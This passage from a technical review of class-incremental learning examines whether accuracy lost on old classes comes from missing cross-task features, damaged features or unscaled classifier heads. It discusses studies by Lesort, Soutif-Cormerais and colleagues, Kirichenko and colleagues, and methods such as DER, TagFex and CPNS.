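Their version concentrates the penalty on the few directions in which outputs change most. In their experiments, one to six directions accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the change. On handwritten digits split into five tasks, with one output layer for all ten classes, the penalty raised accuracy from 19.7 to 77.9 per cent, compared with 19.8 for EWC and 56.7 for ordinary replay. A simpler penalty on all output directions did about as well, at 80.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the targeted penalty raised accuracy only from 17.5 to 32.0 per cent. Preserving old outputs can make a distinguishing feature useful, but the network still has to learn that feature from the new task's images and a few old ones.

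## How much of the lost accuracy is due to missing features

When a network trained on tasks in sequence labels a cardinal as a tanager, we can't tell from the label whether it has forgotten how to detect the crest, never learned to, or detects it but gives it no weight. One way to narrow this down is to prevent all forgetting and measure how much accuracy is still lost.

### Frozen features and frozen heads

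Lesort did this in 2022 with frozen feature extractors from pretrained networks. For CIFAR-10, the extractor came from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100. For three other datasets, which contain photographs of pets, flowers and birds (CUB-200), Lesort used four standard networks pretrained on ImageNet. Lesort split each dataset into five tasks and trained only a linear layer on the frozen features. The rows of this layer that belong to one task form a head. Lesort trained each head to separate its own task's classes, using only that task's images, and froze it before the next task began.

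Lesort then tested the same weights in two ways. In the first, the network received the task's identity and chose only among the classes of that task's head. In the second, it chose among the classes of all five heads. Accuracy was much lower in the second test, although no forgetting could have occurred in the features or the heads.

Part of the drop occurs because choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two. To estimate that part, Lesort used a nearest-mean classifier, which averages the features of each class's training images and gives a new image the label of the closest average. This classifier uses all the features unchanged, so it can't select the wrong ones. It also lost accuracy in the second test, but much less than the linear heads did.

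Another possible cause is that some heads simply give higher scores than others. Lesort writes the score of class $k$ as

$$s_k = \|u\|\,\|v_k\|\cos\theta_k + b_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features $u$ and the class's weights $v_k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. A head with longer weight vectors or larger constants would win too often. A weight-normalised layer drops $\|v_k\|$ and $b_k$, so that only the angles matter. It lost about as much accuracy as the ordinary layer. Lesort concluded that the heads had come to rely on local spurious features, which separate the classes within a task but not across the sequence.

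### Heads without a common scale

The four birds from the earlier example produce the same pattern, because both heads use colour and ignore the crest. Normalising the weights doesn't help, because the rows for cardinals and tanagers point in the same direction, so the two classes then tie. The nearest-mean classifier gets every bird right because the four averages are all different.

But the crest was among the features all along. Lesort's results therefore show only that a layer trained one task at a time used the pretrained networks' features poorly. Those features may still have been enough to tell all the classes apart.

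The heads may also fail because training never put their scores on a common scale. Adding the same vector $a$ to every row of a head changes all of its scores by the same amount,

$$(v_k + a)\cdot u = s_k + a\cdot u,$$

and leaves the probabilities within the task unchanged. The task's loss therefore does nothing to determine $a$. In the bird example, adding (0, 1) to the rows for cardinals and jays and (0, −1) to those for tanagers and buntings would correct every error. A cardinal would then score 3 as a cardinal and 2 as a tanager, while a tanager would score 1 and 4. Within their own tasks, both heads would behave exactly as before.

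Here the neglected crest and the missing common scale are the same fault. In real networks one could occur without the other, and Lesort's controls can't separate their effects. Weight normalisation removes differences in length and in the constants, but it doesn't add the missing vector. The nearest-mean classifier doesn't select features, and it also measures every class by distance in the same space, so its scores are comparable from the start. Its smaller loss could come from either advantage. Part of Lesort's gap, perhaps a large part, may well arise because the heads were never trained against one another.

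Hidekel and Raviv trained a network with EWC on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9. It classified 84.4 per cent of the old digits correctly when choosing only among those five, but when choosing among all ten, it labelled 98.7 per cent of them as new digits. Their own penalty on changes in the outputs reduced this confusion to zero. The penalty also affects the features, so this doesn't prove that EWC's features were good enough. But the network trained with EWC could still tell the old digits apart well, so it is unlikely to have forgotten them.

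### Training with and without cross-task features

A frozen extractor can't show what happens when the network has to learn its own features. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, trained extractors from scratch in two ways. They distinguish within-task features, which separate classes of the same task, from cross-task features, which separate classes of different tasks. For an image of class $y$ in task $t$, one extractor learned from the usual loss over the set $A$ of all classes so far. The other learned from a loss over only the classes $C_t$ of the image's own task:

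$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{j\in A}e^{s_j}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{j\in C_t}e^{s_j}}.$$

Both networks trained on the new images together with stored ones. After each task, the researchers froze both extractors and retrained both last layers on the balanced set of stored images, using the loss over all classes. This counters the bias towards recent classes and puts the scores on a common scale, which Lesort's heads lacked. Any remaining difference between the two networks should come from their features.

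The table shows final accuracy in per cent. "With" and "without" refer to the cross-task comparisons in the extractor's loss.

| Data set | 20 stored images per class, without | 20 stored images per class, with | All data, without | All data, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 34.8 | 40.6 | 56.6 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 26.8 | 34.2 | 51.8 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet subset, 25 tasks | 26.4 | 31.7 | 62.1 | 70.6 |

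With ten tasks, the full accuracy gap is 32 points, from 34.8 to 66.8. Storing all the data recovers 21.8 points even without comparing classes across tasks, and adding those comparisons recovers the other 10.2. With 20 tasks, cross-task features account for 15.2 of 40.2 points. Their share grows with the number of tasks, as expected, because smaller tasks leave more pairs of classes that are never compared in training. On the ImageNet subset, cross-task features account for 8.5 of 44.2 points.

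These shares depend on the order of the steps. If the researchers had added the cross-task comparisons first, while the memory was still small, the comparisons would have accounted for only 5.8 of the 32 points. The test also measures only what the comparisons add. An extractor trained without them still learns features from ten tasks, and a feature that separates two classes within one task may also separate classes from different tasks, which is presumably how the extractor reaches 56.6 per cent. The tasks followed a standard random order of classes, so cross-task features might account for a larger share if similar classes were put into different tasks.

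With only five stored images per class, the cross-task comparisons lowered accuracy over 20 tasks from 15.1 to 12.5 per cent. Over ten tasks, accuracy was 19.1 per cent with them and 20.1 without, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Five photographs of a cardinal probably show too little of what cardinals have in common, so the comparisons mostly compare many new images with a few old ones that the network can memorise.

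The CIFAR-100 runs used a ResNet-32, which is a small network. With 20 stored images per class, its accuracy is far below the 65.1 per cent that Kim and colleagues' best method reached a year later with no stored images. A pretrained network also already has many features before it trains on the first task. The figure of 10 points in 32 is therefore best read as an estimate for small networks trained from scratch.

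### Two ways to count forgetting

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also argue that the usual measure of forgetting is misleading in this setting. It subtracts the network's current accuracy on a task from its best accuracy on that task. When CIFAR-100 is split into ten tasks, the network chooses among 10 classes right after the first task and among 100 at the end, so its accuracy would fall even if it remembered everything.

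Their alternative keeps the question the same. Let $b_k^t$ be the accuracy of the network after task $t$ on all the classes of the first $k$ tasks, when it may choose only among those classes. Cumulative forgetting is the drop from the best value,

$$\max_{i \le t} b_k^i - b_k^t,$$

averaged over the earlier values of $k$.

In the bird example, the network that relies on colour mislabels every cardinal and jay after the second task, so its classic forgetting of the first task is 100 points. But its cumulative forgetting is zero, because it still never mistakes one for the other.

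On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks with 20 stored images per class, classic forgetting was 28.8 points and cumulative forgetting was 0.4. Over 20 tasks, the figures were 39.9 and 0.6. Even with two stored images per class, cumulative forgetting over ten tasks was only 4.0 points, while classic forgetting was 81.6.

A cumulative value near zero rules out a large net loss of the ability to tell old classes apart, which is what most people would understand by forgetting. The network may still have lost some of this ability, because replay keeps teaching it to separate the old classes and these gains can hide losses. When the memory held all the data, cumulative accuracy rose as more tasks arrived. The measure also records only drops from an earlier level, which is already low after a few tasks with a small memory.

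### The rest of the gap

If forgetting is so small, something else must explain the 21.8 points that the larger memory restored. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggest that training on classes together helps the network learn each of them. As the memory grew, accuracy within each task rose for both kinds of extractor, but the advantage that cross-task comparisons gave in finding the right task stopped growing at about 50 stored images per class.

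Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, tested whether training on data from different stages together helps even when nothing is forgotten. They saved a copy of the feature extractor after every stage, joined the features of all the copies, and trained a linear classifier on them with the data from every stage. They compared this ensemble with a single network trained at each stage on all the data so far. In their simplest test, the networks learned to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, then small digits from large ones in noisy images. The final test was to tell odd from even in noisy images. The single network did better than the ensemble, even though the ensemble had kept every feature it learned.

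Their explanation is similar to the one for local cues, since neither stage alone rewards a feature that would be useful for both. But the jointly trained network also did better when the researchers randomly divided ordinary image sets into four parts. All four parts followed the same distribution, so there were no new classes to confuse with old ones. Training on a quarter of the images at a time evidently produces weaker features for more general reasons, so missing cross-task features don't account for the whole shortfall.

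The last layer may also account for some of the lost accuracy. In Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues' comparison, it had 500 images per class to learn from with the larger memory and 20 with the smaller one. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (*Heads collapse, features stay*, 2025) separate "shallow" forgetting, a loss of accuracy at the network's output, from "deep" forgetting, a loss that remains when they train a new linear classifier on the frozen features. A small memory was enough to prevent deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took a much larger one. The gap between the two closed only when the memory held nearly all the old data. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting.

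They attribute this to the features of each class's training images converging almost to a single point late in training. Many different boundaries then separate the stored images perfectly, but most of them put some of the images that were not stored on the wrong side. The stored images alone therefore don't determine which boundary the last layer should learn.

In their theory, an old class without any replay behaves like one the network has never seen. Its average features keep only the components that the current classes don't use, and weight decay multiplies these by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, about 37 per cent of their original size would remain after 20,000 steps.

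A network can have low deep forgetting and still lack useful features. Deep forgetting is the drop from the accuracy that a linear classifier reached on a task right after the network learned it, so a crest detector that never existed can't contribute to it. It is also measured on one task at a time, so it shows whether cardinals are still separable from jays, but not whether they are separable from tanagers.

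### Absent, or present but unused

The experiments on simplicity bias found that networks can ignore a complex cue completely when a simple one is available. In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested whether networks still learn features for the ignored cue, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One of their data sets was Waterbirds, in which land birds and water birds appear on backgrounds that match the bird in 95 per cent of the training images. A standard network classified 73.8 per cent of images correctly in its worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7 per cent. It had learned the birds nearly as well as a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start, which scored 95.5 per cent.

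The remedy is to discard the last layer and train a new one on a small set of images in which every group is equally common, leaving the extractor unchanged. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent. Group DRO trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst group and requires a group label for every training example.

| Data set | Standard training | New last layer | Group DRO |
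|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent because the background is helpful in most images. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used the same procedure to judge feature quality and, according to Kirichenko and colleagues, found that features from standard training are highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as group DRO.

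For a network that learns tasks in sequence, the important case is a shortcut that matches the label in every training image. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with joined images, in which the upper half showed a zero or a one and the lower half showed something harder to classify. When the upper half always matched the label in training, the networks were wrong on every image in the worst group, where the halves disagreed. A new linear classifier trained on the networks' features could still tell sevens from nines and coats from dresses in the lower half, but it did much less well with cars and trucks, where the difference in difficulty between the halves was greatest. When the upper half didn't match the label in only 1 per cent of the training images, the classifier could distinguish all three pairs with high accuracy.

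Unlike these networks, which had no pretraining, the Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet and had probably learned much about birds from it. This may be why it scored 94 per cent on grey backgrounds even after training without any exceptions.

Retraining only the last layer does not always stop a network from relying on shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network follow shape when shape and texture conflict. Retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures raised the rate at which it followed shape from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4 per cent. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but remains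 susceptible to spurious cues.

### Where the shortcut sits

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage. They divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer. They trained some blocks on clean data and, at the same time, others on data with a shortcut, so that each block could adapt to its neighbours during training. The shortcuts were a watermark on CIFAR-10 images, the background in Waterbirds, and the link between gender and hair colour in CelebA. In the main runs, they made the shortcut agree with the label in 127 of every 128 training images.

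In pretrained networks, a last layer trained on clean data removed 67 to 88 per cent of the errors that the shortcut had added, even though all the features came from the shortcut data. For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the shortcut raised the error rate from 2.1 to 18.2 per cent. The clean last layer removed about 10.8 of these 16.1 percentage points and left 5.3. This agrees well with the earlier results on retraining, and the remaining errors measure how much was lost in the features themselves.

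Accuracy fell further without pretraining. The error rate of the same network trained from scratch rose from 7.1 to 36.7 per cent. A clean last layer recovered a similar share of the lost accuracy, about two thirds, which left roughly 10 percentage points of added error. So networks that learn their features from the task alone seem to learn poorer ones.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also tried the reverse, combining features from clean data with a last layer trained on the shortcut data. On Waterbirds and CIFAR-10, this removed more than 99 per cent of the added errors, because the clean features represented the background or the watermark too weakly for the last layer to make much use of it. Replacing either the features or the last layer therefore removes most of the errors, and the two shares add up to far more than 100 per cent. The share of the loss due to the features depends on what happens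 to the last layer.

These figures may not carry over well to learning in sequence. The clean data behind them contained every class, and the remedy for the cardinal would need images of cardinals and tanagers to be available together. The shortcut data also included a few exceptions, which the data for a single task may lack.

### Features learned and then damaged

On a rival account, the network does learn the useful features, and later training damages them. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe this damage one feature at a time. They treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, with a vector $\phi_i$ whose length gives its strength. A layer may hold more features than it has dimensions, so the vectors overlap. The capacity of a feature,

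$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2},$$

is 1 if its vector is at right angles to all the others, and lower if later layers can read it only with interference. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6 between them, it is 0.74 each. If one of them shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41.

Training on a new task can turn a feature's vector towards others, which increases their overlap, or shrink it, which the researchers call fading. Both reduce the feature's capacity, which a new last layer can't restore. If the vector changes but keeps its capacity, the old last layer misreads the feature, but a new one could read it.

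In their simplified model, the data directly supply the activity of each feature, and training adjusts the feature vectors and a linear readout. If the new task activates none of the old features, their vectors receive no gradient. The old features are most at risk when the new task activates them but uses them differently or not at all. In simulations with 80 features, 20 dimensions and five tasks, such tasks caused far more forgetting than tasks with separate features, and the forgetting was worse in deeper networks.

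The class-incremental version of the model links this damage to shared cues. With cross-entropy over all classes, training on the new task adds the following term to the change in $\phi_i$ for every old class $c$:

$$-\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[p_c(x)\, f_i(x)\right] v_c.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activity of the feature, and the average is over the new images. The term is large only if the new images activate the feature and the network assigns them a high probability of belonging to the old class. Images of tanagers meet both conditions, because tanagers are red and the network at first classifies them as cardinals. Training then reduces the cardinal class's weight on the colour feature. The two accounts are compatible because the same shared cue causes both the confusion and the damage.

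Masip and colleagues then examined a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, trained on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes. The network received the task's identity at test time. They found its features with a crosscoder, a tool that describes several versions of a network in terms of one common set of features, and followed the five most important features of each task. As accuracy on old tasks fell, these features faded, meaning their vectors became shorter, while the overlap between them stayed much the same. They then built a new classifier that read the features in their changed directions. It restored accuracy on the first task but improved it little on the others, so fading seems to have caused most of the lost accuracy.

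In a class-incremental run of the same experiment, the vectors shrank less sharply and overlap appeared to be the greater problem. The study is small, and Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary. In the first task, telling dogs from trucks, several of the most important features responded to grass or asphalt, so some of what faded was a shortcut. A crosscoder can find only features that the network had at some stage, so it would miss a crest detector that training never produced. We therefore can't tell from these results how many features were missing from the beginning.

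*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found less permanent damage. It used a linear map to realign a later network's features with the earlier ones. For networks trained with LwF, accuracy on an old task after this realignment stayed nearly constant as further tasks were added. Much of the detailed information had moved rather than disappeared. The results may differ from those for the Vision Transformer simply because LwF protects the old outputs during training, whereas the transformer had no protection.

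### Similar tasks

If later training damages features that both tasks use, forgetting should depend on how similar the tasks are. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) varied similarity gradually by mixing data from the first task into a dissimilar second one, and forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) distinguished feature similarity from readout similarity and usually found that forgetting peaked at intermediate values of each. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when feature and readout similarity were about equal.

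In Masip and colleagues' model, accuracy on the old task fell by 21 per cent of its original level when the two tasks used all the same features in the same way. It fell by 33 per cent when they used the features in opposite ways, and by 36 per cent when the old features told the network nothing about the new task. In the first case, training a new readout recovered almost all the lost accuracy, because the second task had only made the features stronger than they were when the old readout was trained.

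The peak appears only in some settings. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a mathematical analysis, found it only when the model has far more parameters than it needs. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) shows that, for linear models, more similar tasks always improve average performance but can increase forgetting. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in its experiments that the effect varied with the complexity of the tasks. In one set, forgetting was highest for the most similar tasks and about half as high for less similar ones, while another comparison showed no effect of similarity.

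All of these studies measure how well a network still performs its old tasks, not whether it confuses old classes with new ones. Training on a second task with red and blue birds should preserve the colour feature that separates cardinals from jays. Performance on the old tasks may therefore drop only slightly when the tasks are very similar, but that is also when a new class is most likely to share the only cue that the network has learned for an old one.

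## Collisions between frozen old features and new ones

Expansion methods freeze the old features, so later training can't damage them. But an extractor that hasn't learned to detect crests before it is frozen can't learn to afterward, so these methods don't solve the problem of missing features. Most of the research on feature collision concerns DER.

### How DER learns a new task

In task $t$, the new extractor $F_t$ starts as a copy of the previous task's extractor, $F_{t-1}$. The linear layer's weights on the old features carry over from the previous task, and its weights on the new features start at random values.

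The new extractor trains on the new images and the stored ones with two losses. The main loss is cross-entropy over all classes so far, computed from all the features. The auxiliary loss uses only the new features $F_t(x)$ and a temporary classifier, which has one output for each new class and a single further output for all the old classes together. The total is

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda_a L_{\text{aux}},$$

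where $\lambda_a$ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss. If the new task consists of tanagers and buntings, the temporary classifier has to choose between "tanager", "bunting" and "old". It has no access to the old features, so the new extractor itself must learn something that separates the new birds from the old ones.

DER then freezes all the extractors and retrains the linear layer from scratch on a subset with the same number of images from each class. This reduces the bias towards new classes.

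Yan and colleagues tested these parts on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with 2,000 stored images. Final accuracy was 40.8 per cent without expansion, 63.1 per cent with expansion, and 65.3 per cent with both expansion and the auxiliary loss. To examine the features separately from the classifier, they fitted a linear layer on data from all classes seen so far and let it choose only among the classes of one task at a time. On this test, DER's accuracy on old tasks rose by 1.4 points on average as more tasks arrived, while the accuracy of five other methods fell by 3 to 16 points.

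DER therefore forgets very little about how to separate the classes within a task, but it is still less accurate than joint training. Averaged over all steps, its accuracy was 3.6 points lower with five tasks, 7.4 with 20 and 9.3 with 50. One would expect the gap to grow if small tasks reward fewer attributes. But with more tasks, each extractor also learns from fewer new images, which may weaken its features regardless of shared cues.

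### What the old extractor left out

Zhang and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph. They first published their paper in March 2026 and have since revised and retitled it. Their results below come from the version of 19 November 2026, except where an earlier version is named. The graph represents how a photograph comes about:

$$Y \rightarrow F_c \rightarrow X \leftarrow F_s.$$

The species $Y$ determines the causal factors $F_c$, such as plumage, bill and crest. These factors and the background factors $F_s$, such as branches or sky, produce the photograph $X$. $Y$ does not directly affect $F_s$, but the two can still correlate in the training data.

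$F_c$ contains minimal sufficient subsets, written $F_{\text{mc}}^i$. Each is a set of real attributes that is just enough for the current task. A task may have several such sets, so they are indexed by $i$. For telling cardinals from jays, colour alone is one set and bill shape is another. The crest belongs to none, because both birds have it.

The graph is equally compatible with a network that stops learning at one of these subsets and one that learns every attribute of a cardinal. The argument that training stops at a subset relies on ERM's tendency to favor a few easy cues and on the training signal fading as margins grow.

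Freezing then makes the omission permanent in the old extractor. If $F_1$ gives a cardinal and a tanager the same features, no later layer can use those features to tell the two birds apart. But the network as a whole can still learn the difference, because the new extractor trains on both tanagers and stored cardinals, and both of DER's losses reward it for separating them.

A small memory makes that reward weak. Suppose a network trains on 500 photographs of tanagers and 20 stored photographs of cardinals, roughly the proportion in the last of ten tasks on CIFAR-100. If it detects only colour, it does best by giving every red bird a 0.96 probability of being a tanager. The error is then 0.04 on each tanager and 0.96 on each cardinal, or about 38 in total. With 500 photographs of each species, the error would be 0.5 on every bird, or 500 in total. So the signal that could build a crest detector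 is about 13 times weaker with the small memory, and the network can weaken it further by memorising the 20 cardinals.

If the new extractor learns to rely on colour, its features collide with the old ones, because both extractors respond to a cardinal's red, one as evidence for "cardinal" and the other as evidence for "tanager". *Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning* gives a similar example with red apples and red berries.

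### When a reward for different features backfires

Old and new features may collide because they respond to the same attributes. Zhang and colleagues argue that rewarding the new extractor for responding to different ones can make the confusion worse, because similar species often differ in the details of an attribute they share. Cardinals and tanagers, for example, have bills of different shapes. If the old features already respond to bills, a reward for novelty may push the new extractor towards another part of the bird, leaving the difference between the bills unlearned.

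Their proposition compares two sets of features that the new extractor might learn. One set, $C_s$, keeps the fine detail of shared attributes, while the other, $C_d$, uses alternative cues. Let $L_{\text{sup}}$ be the classification loss, $D$ a penalty that is higher the more the new features resemble the old ones, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Training with the penalty minimises $L_{\text{sup}} + \beta D$, and the alternative cues have the lower total if

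$$L_{\text{sup}}(C_d) - L_{\text{sup}}(C_s) < \beta\,[D(C_s) - D(C_d)].$$

Suppose the shared attributes give a classification loss of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.4, and the alternative cues give 0.30 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the total losses are 0.33 and 0.32, so the alternative cues have the lower total even though they classify less well. With $\beta = 0.1$, the totals are 0.29 and 0.31, so the shared attributes have the lower total.

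The proposition is just a rearrangement of these two totals that gives the condition under which a reward for diversity would outweigh better classification. It leaves open whether any real network meets that condition. It also doesn't describe how DER is trained, because neither of DER's losses contains $D$, which Zhang and colleagues call an "analytical" penalty. The auxiliary loss rewards features that separate new classes from old ones, and more detailed features of the bill would do that just as well as an entirely new attribute.

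The argument is more relevant to methods that constrain the new features explicitly. *Dynamic expansion orthogonal network for class-incremental learning* (2026), for instance, uses an orthogonal feature space to constrain the features of each new task. The paper's rationale is that existing expansion methods make poor use of knowledge from earlier tasks, which blurs the boundaries of the earlier classes. It is an open question whether the constraint also causes such a network to lose fine detail.

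### Diversity that helps

Some methods that seek diverse features do better than DER. The best documented is TagFex, proposed in *Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning*. It tries to give the new extractor more features to choose from, without penalizing those that resemble the old ones.

TagFex trains a separate model without labels alongside the extractor for the new task. This model learns to recognise altered copies of the same image, much as OCM does, which encourages it to represent attributes that training on the labels doesn't reward. It also learns to predict its own earlier features, so that it keeps what it learned in previous tasks. An attention layer combines this model's features with those of the new extractor, and a classifier learns the current classes from the combined features. TagFex then trains the new extractor to reproduce that classifier's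 probabilities. At test time it uses only the ordinary extractors and the linear layer, so the finished network is no larger than DER's.

The table gives final accuracy in per cent. BEEF is another expansion method, which builds on energy-based models.

| Data set and split | DER | BEEF | TagFex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ten tasks of 10 classes | 64.35 | 60.98 | 68.23 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes, then 10 at a time | 65.27 | 63.51 | 70.33 |
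| ImageNet-100, ten tasks of 10 classes | 66.71 | 68.78 | 70.84 |
| ImageNet-100, 50 classes, then 10 at a time | 71.08 | 70.98 | 75.54 |
| ImageNet-1000, ten tasks of 100 classes | 58.83 | 58.67 | 61.45 |

TagFex keeps an extra model in memory during training, which on ImageNet-100 takes up about as much space as 300 stored images. When DER got 300 more images to compensate, its average accuracy over ten tasks was 77.6 per cent, still below TagFex's 79.3.

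TagFex's extractors also resembled one another less than DER's did. On images from the first task, the average centred kernel alignment (CKA) was about 0.2 between TagFex's extractors and about 0.35 between DER's. CKA compares the similarities that two extractors assign to the same pairs of images, and a value of 1 means that their features are identical up to rotation and scale.

This doesn't prove that the lower similarity caused the improvement. Without the step in which the new extractor learns from the mixture, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks was 64.45 per cent, almost the same as DER's. With that step, but with a label-free model that did not keep its earlier features, accuracy was 65.86 per cent. More than half of the gain therefore depended on the features the label-free model had accumulated over earlier tasks. The extractors may have become less alike because each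 learned more about its images.

In the four-bird example, TagFex might still miss the crest. Its label-free model could easily learn to detect crests in the first task. But the new extractor learns only the mixture's probabilities for the current classes, and neither tanagers nor buntings have a crest.

### Old birds labelled as new ones

CUB-200 contains images of 200 bird species, annotated with attributes such as bill shape and wing colour. The species are often very similar, and each has only about 30 training photographs. The network learns 100 species first and then 20 more at a time.

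Zhang and colleagues measured each old species' overlap with the new ones as the similarity between its attributes and those of the most similar new species. They then grouped the old species by overlap and measured the old-to-new error, the share of old-class test images that DER labelled as a class of the newest task. Groups with more overlap had higher error.

Shared cues would produce this pattern, but a network trained on all 200 species at once would presumably also make more mistakes between birds that look alike. Attributing the pattern to learning in sequence would require showing that the error rises more steeply with overlap for DER than for a jointly trained network. It would also help to check the errors in the other direction, because if two species are simply hard to tell apart, new birds should get old labels about as often as old birds get new ones.

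CPNS, Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy, lowered the old-to-new error across the overlap groups, so at least some of these errors are avoidable even though the birds are similar. This doesn't establish that missing attributes caused the avoidable errors, because changing the loss can also shift the balance between old and new classes.

An earlier version of the paper gives the memory size as 2,000 images. If the bird experiments used the same size, DER could keep about 20 of the 30 photographs of each of the first 100 species when it began the second task, and about 11 by the last task. The imbalance would then be much milder than on CIFAR-100, and a shortage of old photographs would explain less of the confusion.

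Zhang and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to make heat maps of the image regions that contribute most to a prediction. For similar species from successive tasks, DER's heat maps concentrated on a few small regions, and the highlighted body parts differed from task to task, as expected from the argument about alternative cues. But an earlier version of the paper described DER's heat maps on the same data set as scattered and easily influenced by branches and grass. The two descriptions may fit different photographs, and a handful of heat maps can't show which is typical.

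Changing the photographs gives firmer evidence. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, DER's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 48.6 per cent. In a separate test, they masked one part of the bird's body, and accuracy fell from 52.9 to 40.5 per cent.

Masking is closer to the problem of collisions than swapping backgrounds is, because it tests for reliance on partial cues rather than on a spurious one. Its result is harder to interpret, though. Two species may differ only in the masked part, so masking can remove information that even a network with complete features might need. It also produces images unlike any in the training data. A jointly trained network would again be the natural control.

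These tests support the view that DER depends on narrow cues, but the link from those cues to confusion between tasks remains an inference. The researchers report the old-to-new error only for conflicting backgrounds. Without the same figure for the original backgrounds, one can't tell whether swapping the background makes the network assign more old birds to new classes or just makes it worse at everything.

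### Necessary and sufficient features

CPNS is an additional loss for expansion methods. It builds on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), a quantity from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Let $x$ stand for a cause being present and $\bar{x}$ for its absence, and let $Y_x$ be the outcome that would follow if one set the cause to $x$. Then

$$\text{PNS} = P(Y_x = y,\; Y_{\bar{x}} \neq y).$$

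This is the probability that the outcome $y$ would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

An earlier version of the paper illustrates the idea with photographs of wolves. Snow in the background may be sufficient to identify a wolf in a limited set of photographs, but it isn't necessary, because a wolf can also appear in a forest. Pointed ears are necessary but not sufficient, since huskies have them too. Elsewhere, the same version calls pointed ears sufficient. The two descriptions can both be true, because pointed ears are sufficient until a later task introduces huskies.

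In CPNS, the cause is the features that the new extractor computes, and the outcome is the right label. For every training image with features $\hat{c}$, the method constructs replacement features $\bar{c}$ that resemble those of a competing class, then applies the classifier to both. The features count as necessary and sufficient for that image if the classifier assigns the right label to $\hat{c}$ and a wrong one to $\bar{c}$.

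Here is an invented result for 100 photographs:

| | Replacement gives right label | Replacement gives wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Actual features give right label | 15 | 70 |
| Actual features give wrong label | 5 | 10 |

The PNS is 0.70, because 70 photographs meet both conditions.

To replace an image's features, the method uses a nearest-neighbour search to find the most similar features in a competing class, then shifts the image's features towards them. A cardinal's features, for example, move towards those of the jays that most resemble it. The replacement is meant to differ only slightly from the original, because almost any classifier would change its answer if the difference were large. Earlier versions had no neighbour search. One changed the features by following the gradient of the loss, and simulated a collision by moving the new features towards what a small network predicted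 from the old ones.

Zhang and colleagues apply this both within a task and across tasks. Within a task, the classifier uses only the new features and chooses among the current classes. Across tasks, it chooses among all classes seen so far, and the old features stay fixed while only the new ones change. This comparison therefore measures what the new extractor contributes.

The quantity to reduce is a risk that counts failures of both kinds. In the notation of an earlier version, with $n$ current images and $N$ images including the stored ones, it is

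$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{c}_i \text{ wrong}] + \mathbb{1}[\bar{c}_i \text{ right}]\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{z}_k \text{ wrong}] + \mathbb{1}[\bar{z}_k \text{ right}]\Big).$$

Here $\hat{z}$ contains the old features and the actual new ones, $\bar{z}$ contains the old features and the replacement, and $\lambda$ weights the cross-task part. For the 100 photographs in the table, one such sum is 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35.

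Counts don't change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can't optimise them directly, and the training loss uses margins instead. One part of the loss raises the margin of the true class when the classifier receives the actual features. The other penalises the network if the true class still scores highest after the replacement. This penalty can remain even when the network classifies every training image correctly, so it can still provide a training signal when cross-entropy provides almost none.

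### Which attributes the loss rewards

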